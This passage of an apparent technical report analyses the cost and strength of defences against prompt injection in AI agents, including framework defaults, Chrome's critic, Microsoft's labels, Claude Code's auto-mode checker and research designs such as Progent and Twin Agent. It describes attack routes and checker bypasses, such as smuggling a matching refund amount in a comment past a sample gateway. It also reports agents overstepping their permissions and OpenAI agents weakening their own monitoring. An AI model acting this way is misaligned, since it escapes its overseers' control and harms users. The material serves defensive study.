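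OpenAI's checks also have gaps. To save time, the check on a user's request starts alongside the agent by default, and OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns that the agent may have run tools before the check fails. Developers can change a setting to make the agent wait. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input checks cover only the first agent in a chain and output checks only the last. In a chain of reader, payer and reporter, neither would cover the payer. OpenAI therefore recommends attaching checks to the tool that has the side effect. But these tool checks don't apply to the framework's built-in tools for running shell commands and controlling a computer, which are among the most dangerous. Developers also don't automatically get the separate reviewer that OpenAI built for Codex, its coding agent.

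In an example from Microsoft, a customer-service system has four agents, and only one can issue refunds. The framework sends every user and agent message to all four, so a malicious customer's text reaches the refund agent too. A developer can restrict which agents may hand over to which others, but all four still receive every message. When an agent fetches text with a tool, the others learn about it only from what that agent writes. This resembles the free-form summaries in the OpenClaw experiment, which let through 2 of 649 attacks.

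According to LangChain's *Subagents*, a sub-agent in the Deep Agents toolkit starts with a clean context so that search results and files don't clutter the main agent's. It inherits the main agent's tools unless the developer lists its own. With this default, a sub-agent that reads email would have the main agent's payment tool, and a malicious email could get it to use that tool without deceiving any other part of the system. The toolkit also adds a general-purpose sub-agent that, according to LangChain, has the same instructions, tools and model as the main agent.

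Later in the same guide, LangChain advises developers to give each sub-agent only the tools it needs, for better focus and security. But in a newer mode, where a sub-agent can inherit the main agent's whole conversation, LangChain recommends leaving the sub-agent's tools unchanged so that it can reuse the text in the prompt cache. Removing the payment tool from the sub-agent could cost as much as letting the cache expire, which raised the cost from about 1 cent to 22 cents in the 40-step example.

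LangChain's *Multi-agent* gives three reasons for using several agents: to manage what is in each one's context, to let different teams maintain different parts, and to work in parallel. It doesn't list security, and the closest it comes is saying that several agents help when a system should unlock an ability only after meeting some condition. It also says that with infinite context and no delay, a developer could put everything into a single prompt.

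Google's framework gives its agents a shared store, which it compares to a digital whiteboard. The reader could write its five fields there, but nothing stops it from also writing the rest of the email. Google's *Safety and Security for AI Agents* describes two ways to set permissions. A tool can act under the agent's own identity, with whatever rights the company grants it, or under the user's, so that the agent can't do anything the user couldn't. Using the clerk's identity doesn't help the invoice assistant much, because the clerk is allowed to make payments. Google adds that users often delegate broader permissions than the agent needs.

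Saboo and Dong (2026), both Google employees, write in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* that in most systems with several agents, every agent connects to the database through the same shared connections. They give no figures. If they are right, most such systems never had separate permissions that could be merged.

Saboo and Dong recommend giving each agent its own key to sign its changes to the database, running generated code in a sandbox, and putting a gateway with fixed rules between the model and the database. The signature shows which agent made a change, but a deceived refund agent would sign a fraudulent refund with a valid key. Only the gateway could stop that refund. Their demonstration gateway is only sample code, but developers copy sample code, and this one has a flaw. It lets a refund through if the correct amount, $149.00, appears anywhere in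 the text of the database command, so an attacker could get a much larger refund through by adding that number as a comment.

None of these defaults is hard to change, and a developer who knows about the danger could build the four-part assistant in any of the four frameworks. Microsoft makes developers responsible for validating inputs, securing data flows and configuring tools. A developer who splits an agent for speed and accepts the defaults will usually get agents with different contexts or different tools, but not both.

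### The separate checker in Chrome

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a boundary that Google built specifically for safety into its browser agent. A planning model reads web pages and proposes the next action, such as clicking a button. Before the browser carries out the action, a second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether it serves the user's goal. The critic receives a description of the action but not the web page, so text on a malicious page can't reach it directly. If the critic rejects an action, it sends the planner the reason, and the planner tries something else. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

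Parker cites Willison's dual-model pattern and CaMeL as partial inspirations for Chrome's design, which is less strict than either because its planner reads untrusted text. The planner can therefore respond to what it finds on a page, which CaMeL's fixed program often can't do. However, an attacker can still control the planner, and then only has to make it propose something that looks reasonable to the critic. In the invoice assistant, paying a supplier would look reasonable even with the wrong account number, unless the critic could check the supplier register. The critic's feedback to the planner carries the same risk as a log of blocked payments.

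A second boundary limits which websites the agent can use. In the full design, a gate that receives no web content sorts relevant sites into two groups: those the agent may only read, and those where it may also click and type. An agent shopping for a recipe's ingredients might be allowed to read the recipe site but act only on the supermarket's. A malicious comment under the recipe then couldn't send the agent to the user's email account. Google launched with a simpler version that tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act. Parker says the right balance is hard to find before seeing how the limits affect users' tasks, and promises to reduce "unnecessary friction".

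Chrome also scans each page for injections while the planner is working, and blocks actions based on any page that fails. Like OpenAI's default check, the scan saves time by running in parallel, but the agent can't act before it finishes. The browser asks the user before the agent visits a banking or medical site or signs in with a saved password, and the agent tries to ask before it buys something or sends a message.

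Google has kept the critic as its models have improved. Eight months later, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) still listed it as a main protection for the agent, along with the limits on websites and human approval of high-stakes actions. Neither Parker nor Berschadski gives an attack success rate, the added delay or the number of legitimate actions the critic rejects. Chrome shows that a large company will accept the expense and delay of a separate checker in a consumer product, but outsiders can't tell how large these are or how much protection the checker adds.

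### Microsoft's labels

Microsoft is working on a more general boundary, based on research by Costa, Salem and colleagues (2025). Their system, FIDES, gives each piece of data two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may see it. Anything the agent derives from several pieces of data gets the strictest combination of their labels. Ordinary software checks the labels against a policy before each tool call, whatever the model has decided.

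Microsoft's *Information-flow control* shows how this can prevent a leak even without an attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer the emails in his inbox. One is from Priya and contains unpublished sales figures, and another is from Marco, who would like to know them. Once the agent has read both, only people allowed to read both emails may see what it writes:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

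The agent therefore can't reply to Marco without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the result would be {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could reply by itself.

Labels can create a boundary inside a single context. The agent starts with all its tools and loses the sensitive ones when it reads untrusted text. FIDES can also hide that text from the main model and have a second model without tools read it, as in Willison's design. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES for the company's Agent Framework in May, with hiding as the default. Hiding the text adds a model call, but the main model doesn't have to read long untrusted documents.

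The labels would be awkward for the invoice assistant. If the payment tool refuses untrusted data, the first email blocks every later payment, and the clerk has to approve all fifty. Hiding the emails doesn't help, because the account numbers the second model extracts from them are untrusted too. If the tool accepts untrusted data, the labels no longer protect against a false account number. As with CaMeL, the company would need a rule based on the supplier register. Microsoft's prototype can look up such information before allowing an action. For example, it can check who belongs to a chat channel before the agent posts there.

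So far, these are mostly tools for experimenting. FIDES is an optional part of Microsoft's Agent Framework, and Microsoft labels it experimental. If a developer forgets to label a tool, FIDES treats it as trusted and public. In GitHub's command-line coding agent, users have to turn on the protection through a hidden setting, and the policies cover only some tools. Microsoft says that most agents in production rely on a warning in their instructions or a handwritten list of permitted actions. It gives no data for this and is promoting an alternative, but the claim fits what Pan and colleagues heard in their interviews.

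Microsoft's main argument for labels is that they let agents work with less supervision, because people have to approve only the cases that matter. A labelled agent has more overhead than a monolithic agent that acts freely, but it may be cheaper than one that asks a clerk about every payment. If the clerk earns $30 an hour and takes 30 seconds over each request, an approval costs 25 cents. A boundary that made four out of five requests unnecessary would save 20 cents per invoice, enough to cover the 14 cents of extra tokens that CaMeL used on Gemini. Only a company that would otherwise insist on approvals would get that saving.

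### Agents with many accounts

Most of the business agents in Pan and colleagues' interviews do one job and have few powers. Consumer agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse act through many accounts the user connects. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026), Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases. Like the invoice assistant, such an agent combines text from strangers, private data and the power to spend money. But it has no fixed job from which a developer could work out which combinations to forbid.

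Each new account can be both a source of malicious text and a target for it. With *n* accounts, there are *n*(*n* − 1) routes by which text in one can trigger an action in another, so three accounts give 6 routes and ten give 90. A developer could write rules for 6 routes by hand, but for 90 it is more practical to use something like Microsoft's labels or Chrome's critic, which don't need a separate rule for every pair.

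Users of such an agent can see which accounts they have connected and when it asks for approval, but not whether the model that reads their email can also spend their money. To find out, they would need a published design, like the one Google released for Chrome, or an outside test.

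## Permission checks in coding agents, 2025 to 2026

Google hasn't published how often Chrome's critic stops an attack or how much delay it adds. Anthropic has published much more about its coding agent, Claude Code. Users gradually stopped checking the agent's actions, and a second model took over the checking.

Claude Code reads and edits a programmer's own files, fetches web pages, and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system that can do anything from running a test to erasing a disk. It is a monolithic agent except for the step that approves its actions. When Anthropic launched it in 2025, the user had to approve most actions that changed a file, ran a command or used the network before Claude Code could take them.

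### How users stopped checking

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Users who approve nearly every request aren't necessarily careless. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user will approve 99.9% of requests. It is more telling that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval but only 3% of its individual requests. This is still ambiguous, since people can reject a plan simply because they would do the work differently.

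Many users had also set their agents to skip the requests. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Such a rule can be narrow, such as one that allows only the project's tests. But Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which has practically the same effect because a Python program can run any other command. If these are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule had in effect switched off the check for shell commands. If they are shares of the users who wrote rules, about a quarter of all users had done so. The share of users with such rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the permission checks off.

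This is the third form of collapse, in which the check stays in the product but users switch it off. Users could have avoided the permission requests more safely by running commands in a sandbox. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because each new ability needs configuring and anything that uses the network breaks the isolation.

Anthropic's developers also looked for ways to keep the agent from waiting. Alders (2026), in *Claude Code*, describes a July 1 release that let the agent continue without an answer if the user hadn't replied to its question after about 60 seconds. Anthropic turned this timer off by default in another release in early July.

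### What auto mode reviews

Anthropic introduced auto mode in late March 2026, at first as a preview for business customers on its Team plan. A separate model, called the classifier in Anthropic's documents and the checker here, takes over most approvals. Willison noted at the time, in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that the checker ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 even when the agent ran on a different model. By September it normally ran on Claude Sonnet 5.

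Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out the order of decisions, which is roughly this:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules. Forbidden commands don't run, narrowly permitted ones run immediately, and the user can still insist on approving certain commands in person. Rules broad enough to allow any program don't count while auto mode is on.
2. Most file reading, searching and editing inside the project folder goes ahead without review. Reading changes nothing, and programmers can inspect and undo edits with version control. Edits to sensitive files, such as Claude Code's own settings, are an exception.
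3. The checker reviews nearly everything else, including other shell commands, web requests, edits outside the project and the starting of other agents.

The checker begins with a fast filter. It writes a single token, yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the filter flags an action, the same model looks at the same material again and reasons before it decides. The slow review costs little extra to read, because almost all its input is already in the prompt cache. (Checking in stages is a general way to save money.)

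When the checker blocks an action, the agent has to find another way to do the work or ask the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The agent originally learned why the checker had blocked an action, but in most sessions it now gets only a fixed message that the action was blocked, so it can learn less about what the checker will accept. This avoids part of the problem with the feedback from Chrome's critic.

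### Why the checker can't read the agent's explanations

The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not what the agent writes about those actions or what its tools return.

Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they might persuade the checker to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. Removing tool results protects the checker from text injected into web pages and files. If a file contains an instruction to send passwords to a strange address, the checker never reads it, but it can still detect that the user didn't ask to send passwords there.

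Anthropic also tried showing the checker the full record, but the checker did worse on a test set of overreaching actions. The suspected reasons are that a longer record is harder to read and that the agent's account of its actions influenced the checker's decision. When the checker saw only the actions, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some that the user had plainly requested.

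Withholding information from the checker also makes some actions harder to judge. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job 123, the checker can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or guessed it. Anthropic accepts this in return for better protection against prompt injections.

The checker reads one file from the project, the standing instructions that programmers write for Claude, so text written by other people may still reach it. It also enforces limits that a user states in conversation, such as "don't deploy until I've reviewed this". But when software shortens a long conversation to save space, it can remove the message that states the limit. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any limit that must always hold.

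When one agent gives work to another, a checker watching only the second agent would consider every order that agent received authorised, which would allow boundary laundering. Auto mode therefore reviews the assignment before the second agent starts, each action it takes, and its whole record when it finishes. If the last review finds a problem, auto mode adds a warning to the results but doesn't withhold them.

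The agent itself gets less protection from untrusted text. A separate scanner checks tool results for injections and adds a warning when it finds one. Auto mode separates approving actions from taking them, but the same agent still reads untrusted text and can request commands.

### False alarms and misses

Anthropic tested the checker on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions, 52 real cases where an agent had exceeded what the user authorised, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

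| Measure | Fast filter alone | With the slow review |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses among real overreaching actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses among artificial data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slow review can only release actions the filter has flagged, so it reduces false alarms but adds misses. If one action in a thousand were dangerous, an invented rate, the filter alone would catch about 93 of the 100 dangerous actions in 100,000 and raise about 8,500 false alarms. With the slow review, the checker would catch 83 and raise about 400 false alarms. In this example, Anthropic misses ten more dangerous actions to avoid about 8,100 false alarms, each of which would make the agent stop and look for another route. With 91 false alarms for every real catch, users would probably switch auto mode off too.

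The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, nine of which the checker missed, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent overwrites the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the checker's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

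In March, Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping all checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approved every action.

The checker has improved since then. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then gave the checker more information, such as whether a code repository is public, and the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement seems to carry over to new attacks. On a set that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The attacks are harder than ordinary work, so 7% isn't an estimate of misses in everyday use.

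Reports from customers are harder to interpret. At Gusto, a payroll software company, the checker has blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the checker is useful. But with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block, so false alarms alone could explain Gusto's figure.

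### The test with 1,053 testers

The strongest evidence for replacing human approval is an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which couldn't run even if the tester approved it.

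Of the 1,053 commands, the testers refused 143 (13.6%) and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also gives the number of disagreements, which is enough to calculate the rest of this table.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, about 5%. Requiring approval from both auto mode and a tester would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. At least in these conditions, having a person approve every action as well would have added a lot of waiting and almost no safety.

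But these conditions differ from ordinary work in ways that probably favour the checker. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose, whereas a programmer might look much harder at a command that would delete their own company's customer records. The commands were also clearly dangerous, while the checker's typical mistake is to misjudge whether the user agreed to something. It blocked 89% of them, slightly more than the 83% of real overreaching actions it blocked in March. A checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the same study.

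The effect of session length is harder to dismiss. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the checker's rate stayed the same. The testers had equally little at stake throughout, so fatigue is the most likely explanation. The study is good evidence that auto mode is safer than approval by tired or indifferent people, but it didn't test careful review of a few important actions.

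Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode. If they kept manual approval for their riskiest work, those sessions would contain more harm even if both modes protected users equally well.

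### The new default and who pays for it

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026 (Hall, 2026, *PSA*). A week earlier, Anthropic had stopped charging subscribers for the tokens the checker uses. That leaves delay as the only overhead, *c*, in the deployer's comparison from the start of the report. Anthropic still pays for the computation, though it benefits when customers leave agents running longer.

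The delay is also small compared with waiting for a person. According to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's website, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, although this may be because the most active programmers adopted it first.

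For other customers the change came more slowly.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Auto mode stays optional for Enterprise customers and those who pay by the token. Anthropic plans to make it their default within about a month and to stop charging them for the checker. |
| Late September | A new version of Claude Code starts interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode on every plan. |
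| October 22 | Anthropic announces auto mode as the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, starting the next week. It promises Enterprise administrators an email before their own default changes. |
| November 4 | Claude Code's set-up tool for new agents on Anthropic's developer platform turns on automatic review of their tools by default. |

Anthropic's documentation from September 23 still listed manual approval as the default for Enterprise customers and the checker's tokens as part of their usage. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) shows that the newer version was out by September 28. An administrator can still choose a different default or turn auto mode off.

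Ganglani (2026), in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*, objects that the wider default may have loosened a team's safety without anyone there agreeing to it. That is a fair complaint for a team that read each request, but Anthropic's figures suggest that the new default is safer for a team that approved 97% of them by habit. In both cases, the check changed for people who had never opened their settings, which shows how strongly defaults affect which boundaries survive.

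Some later changes made the checks stricter and others looser. In early November, Anthropic made Claude Code ask the user or refuse when, on some corporate networks, Anthropic's servers can't check an action. Previously, Claude Code fell back on a built-in checker. Three days later, Anthropic stopped requiring approval in auto mode before Claude turns on "mods", small extensions to Claude Code that Claude can write itself. The tools that mods use also no longer trigger a permission request, even if the user has a rule requiring one. Rules that forbid an action still apply.

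Some users have kept human approval for the actions that worry them most. Vorwerck interviewed a cloud engineer at Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but checks each step by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro reviews Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the product, but their exceptions make sense, because checking a few actions that are hard to undo should be less tiring than approving hundreds of commands a day. Anthropic also recommends having a person check high-stakes changes to live systems.

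### An outside test of prompt injection

Anthropic also commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex against prompt injection, with and without their automatic checks. Codex's version, Auto-review, also has a separate reviewer approve actions in place of the user. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios that Anthropic never saw, in which a successful attack would leak data, steal money or capture passwords, and ran each one ten times per model.

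| Agent | Check | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% for each |
| Anthropic's latest models | None | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | None (full access) | 19.03% |

Each single-model percentage is based on 720 attempts. If the 0.09% is an average over the same three Claude models, it represents two successes in 2,160 attempts. The difference between two successes and none is far too small to show that auto mode protected Claude from these attacks. Auto-review clearly helped GPT-5.6 Sol, stopping roughly 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

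The comparison between the two companies has several weaknesses. Anthropic paid for the test and published it while promoting auto mode. Trajectory Labs used its own connection to the browser, so it didn't test the protections in either company's browser extension. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. But Trajectory Labs had refined its attacks against an older Claude model, which should have made them more likely to work on Claude than on GPT-5.6 Sol.

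### Whether training can replace the checker

These results seem to support the view that a well-trained model doesn't need a checker. Claude without a checker resisted far more attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol with one. A company worried only about this kind of attack would gain more by changing its model than by adding a checker. The results also fit Peters-Gill and colleagues' finding that GPT-5.5 gained no measurable security from separation.

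But the attacks in Trajectory Labs' test were fixed, as in that study, so the results don't show how Claude would do against attackers who adapt. The test also can't rule out a low rate of success. Even if all 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.4%, and ten repeats of 72 scenarios provide less information than 720 different attacks. A company whose agents read millions of documents could suffer many successful attacks even at a rate too low for this test to detect.

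Agents can also cause harm without prompt injection or any other attack. Anthropic tuned the checker mainly for these cases, in which the agent overreaches or makes an honest mistake while trying to help. For example, auto mode blocked Claude in three incidents. In one, at Anthropic, Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish it on a public website. In another, it tried to shut down about two thousand running groups of programs and queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. In the third, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full control of the account.

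A model that ignores every injected instruction could still do any of these things. Further training might make them rarer, but a checker that is given only the user's request and the agent's planned action can catch a mistake whatever its cause. The agent must also be unable to change the checker. In October 2026, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that OpenAI's agents had twice taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

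Anthropic has the test results for its own models and could save computing costs by running Claude Code without a checker. Instead, it has made auto mode the default for all its employees. It also has a product to promote, but the three incidents give it a practical reason to keep the checker.

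## Ways to make separation cheaper, and what each gives up

Auto mode saves time by giving most actions a fast check and only the suspicious ones a slow review. Developers can cut the overhead of separation in several other ways. Some leave the boundary about as strong as before, while others let more pass between the separate parts or leave people less to inspect.

### Checking in stages

If a quick check looks at everything and sends a share *f* of it on to a careful check, the average cost is

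cost of the quick check + *f* × cost of the careful check.

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues apply this formula to harmless traffic, which they assume is nearly all the traffic a checker handles. Suppose a careful check of a payment costs 2 cents and a quick one costs 0.2 cents. If the quick check escalates 10% of payments to the careful one, the average cost is 0.4 cents, a fifth of the cost of checking every payment carefully. Only the escalated payments wait for the careful check.

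Anthropic has published figures for a real example, its Constitutional Classifiers, which are models that screen conversations with Claude for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Approving an agent's payments is a different job, but the same methods can reduce the computation needed for either one. The first version increased the computation needed to run Claude by 23.7%, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four designs. Testers tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions, and an attack counted as a serious flaw if it worked on more than five of them.

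| Design | Relative computation | Serious flaws found | Flaws per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of questions and answers | 100 | 13 | 19 |
| One check that reads both together | 150 | 2 | 9 |
| Quick check, then careful check | 27.8 | 5 | 9 |
| Detector inside the model, then careful check | 3.5 | 1 | 5 |

In the third design, the quick check uses about a third as much computation as the careful one and passes about 10% of conversations on to it. By the formula, staging should cut computation to about 43% of what checking everything carefully would take. The actual reduction from the second design was larger, a factor of 5.4, but a newer careful checker accounts for a factor of 3 by itself. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the overhead of the final design at roughly 1% of the computation for Claude Opus 4.

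The testers found too few flaws to rank the last three designs by safety, and their questions and rewards also changed between tests. Still, the table shows no sign that a nearly thirty-fold saving made the system weaker.

One drawback of staging, as the earlier paper by Cunningham and colleagues points out, is that an attack that gets past the quick check never reaches the careful one. If the quick check flags 95% of attacks and the careful check catches 90% of those, together they catch 85.5%. An attacker who learns to evade the quick check can push that figure much lower, however good the careful check is. Developers can reduce this risk by making the quick check very sensitive, since a false alarm only triggers the careful check.

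### Detectors inside the model

The quick check in the cheapest design is a probe. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers and turns it into a score between 0 and 1:

score = *σ*(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *h* holds the activations, training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and *σ* squeezes the result into the right range. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost nothing. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe, compared with 8 billion for a small separate checker.

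Probes also seem to make different mistakes from separate checkers. The probe's scores matched a separate checker's less closely than two separate checkers' scores matched each other, so combining the probe with a separate checker stopped more attacks than either alone.

In exchange for the savings, a developer has to train a new probe for each new model. A company that rents a model over the internet normally can't see its activations, so only the provider can offer this protection. A probe also only raises an alarm. The agent still reads the malicious text and keeps its permissions, so other software has to stop it when the probe's score is high.

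It is less clear whether attackers can deceive a probe more easily than a separate checker. Anthropic argues that a model's internal states are much harder to manipulate than its output. But according to the earlier paper, probes might do worse under direct attack, partly because they are inside the model the attacker is trying to manipulate. Testers later spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the final design and found one serious flaw. That design combines a probe with a separate checker, so the result is only weak evidence of how well a probe would do alone.

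### Checking while the agent keeps working

A check can also run at the same time as the agent's next step, so the wait is the longer of the two times instead of their sum. With a 4-second step and a 3-second check, the wait falls from 7 seconds to 4.

If the check fails, somebody has to undo whatever the agent did in the meantime. That's easy with a search result or a draft, but a sent email can't be taken back. Letting a payment go ahead before the check finishes saves 3 seconds of the clerk's time, worth 2.5 cents at a wage of $30 an hour. If one payment in a thousand fails the check and reversing it costs $50 in staff time, the average cost is 5 cents per payment, twice the saving. If each failed payment is instead an unrecoverable $2,000, the average cost is $2.

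OpenAI's guide to guardrails similarly advises developers to make the agent wait for checks to finish when starting it would be too expensive or risky, and to run checks in parallel when delay matters more than wasted work. An invoice assistant could keep working during the check, as Chrome's agent does during its page scan. For example, it could look up a supplier and hold back only the payment.

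### Permission rules outside the model

Ordinary code can check an action without calling a model. In preliminary measurements, the rule checker in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) took less than 10 milliseconds per decision, most of it on the network request. At that speed, the six checks on one invoice would add less than 0.06 seconds instead of 3.

The effort shifts to writing the rules and keeping them up to date. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a model do most of this work.

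1. Before the agent reads any outside text, a model turns the user's request into a list of permitted tool calls, such as searching for emails from one sender. Software blocks everything else.
2. As the agent learns more, the model proposes changes to the list.
3. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the new list with the old one. If the new list permits nothing extra, it takes effect immediately. If it permits more, it needs approval.

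A change to the agent's permission list needs approval if the new list would allow any action the old one didn't. Even a model that obeys a malicious email therefore can't give the agent new powers without that approval.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and kept task completion about the same. Only 6% of the proposed changes needed approval. The runs that produced the 1.0% figure approved all of those changes automatically, so the protection came from the lists and not from the approval step. The first list alone cut the rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first list and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

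Progent still needs model calls to write and update its rules. A company could write the rules by hand instead, but would have to revise them whenever the tools or the work changed. The agent also remains a single model that both reads strangers' text and can use tools. An attacker can therefore still get it to do anything the rules permit, including paying an inflated bill.

Some rules are also hard to enforce by checking one tool call at a time. A company might forbid an agent to send anything outside the company after it has opened the payroll file. Each action may be fine by itself, and a script the agent runs could do both without either appearing in a tool call. *ActPlane* (2026) therefore enforces rules in the operating system and can connect one event with another. It has the agent write many of the rules, because most depend on details of the project, but the agent's rules can't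 weaken those set by a higher authority.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that external rules can raise the task completion rate, rather than lower it, when they block a mistake that would have damaged the data beyond repair. For such tasks, this benefit offsets part of the overhead even without an attacker.

### Twin Agent: a short hint at each step

Fixed plans and permission lists help little when an agent has to learn from untrusted text as it works. A coding agent that fixes bugs, for example, has to understand bug reports that anyone can write. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) splits such work between two agents. The Explore Agent reads the untrusted text but can't take privileged actions. At each step, it may send a hint of at most 100 or 200 characters, depending on the test, to the Safe Agent, which can take those actions but never sees the text.

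The Explore Agent also sees everything the Safe Agent has done so far, so it doesn't have to summarise the whole report. It sends only what the Safe Agent is missing for its next step, much as video compression stores the changes between frames instead of every full picture. Formally, the best hint *H* minimises

*D*(*π*(*T*, *H*, *I*), *π*(*T*, *U*, *I*)), with the length of *H* at most *b*.

Here *π* is the agent's choice of action, *T* the trusted text, *U* the untrusted text, *I* the Safe Agent's history, and *D* the difference between two actions. In other words, the hint should lead the Safe Agent to act as it would have if it had read everything. The system instructs the Explore Agent to aim for this but doesn't calculate it. A detector then blocks suspicious hints, and the Safe Agent has instructions not to treat hints as orders.

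In the table, the first figure in each cell is the task completion rate and the second is the attack success rate.

| Test and model | No defence | Twin Agent | Stricter separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software bugs, GPT-5.2 | 61.2% / 97.0% | 62.5% / 0% | 0% / 0% (no messages allowed) |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% / 41.5% | 62.9% / 0.1% | 30.9% / 0% (CaMeL) |
| Customer records and finance, GPT-5.2 | 95.0% / 10.0% | 95.0% / 3.3% | – |
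| Customer records and finance, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.7% / 26.7% | 93.3% / 3.3% | – |

Twin Agent kept nearly all of the undefended agent's performance, at about twice the cost on the bug-fixing tasks. The comparison with stricter designs somewhat overstates its advantage. An agent that receives no message about a bug report can't fix the bug, and Hu and colleagues cut CaMeL's retries from ten to three, which lowered its completion rate from about 35%.

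The AgentDojo average also obscures a large drop on tasks in the messaging program Slack, where completion fell from 90.5% to 66.7%. Completion rose in the other three areas. Hu and colleagues don't explain the drop. Slack tasks often involve reading web pages and files, and 200 characters may be too few to pass on what they contain.

Hu and colleagues varied the limit on hint length from 50 to 200 characters and also removed it. Longer hints helped the agent finish more tasks but let more attacks succeed. The researchers measured task completion on only 20 bug-fixing tasks, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

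Twin Agent depends on the assumption that a short text can't get a strong model to do something harmful. Hu and colleagues tested this with attacks designed for their system. The Explore Agent was easy to deceive and always passed on the attacker's hint. At least one such hint got past the detector in 57 of 232 tasks, and the Safe Agent carried out the attack in 11 of those, or 4.7% of all tasks. When Hu and colleagues reran those 11 tasks five times each, no attack succeeded, so they attribute the original successes to chance. Even so, occasional successes matter if an attacker can file many bug reports. If each report had an independent 4.7% chance of success, 20 reports would give a 62% chance of at least one success.

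The bug-fixing test also treats everything except the bug report as trusted. The Safe Agent reads the project's files directly, so an instruction hidden in one of them would bypass the hints. A length limit works against persuasion, which takes space, but not against false facts, since a false account number fits easily into 100 characters.

### Agents that exchange internal states

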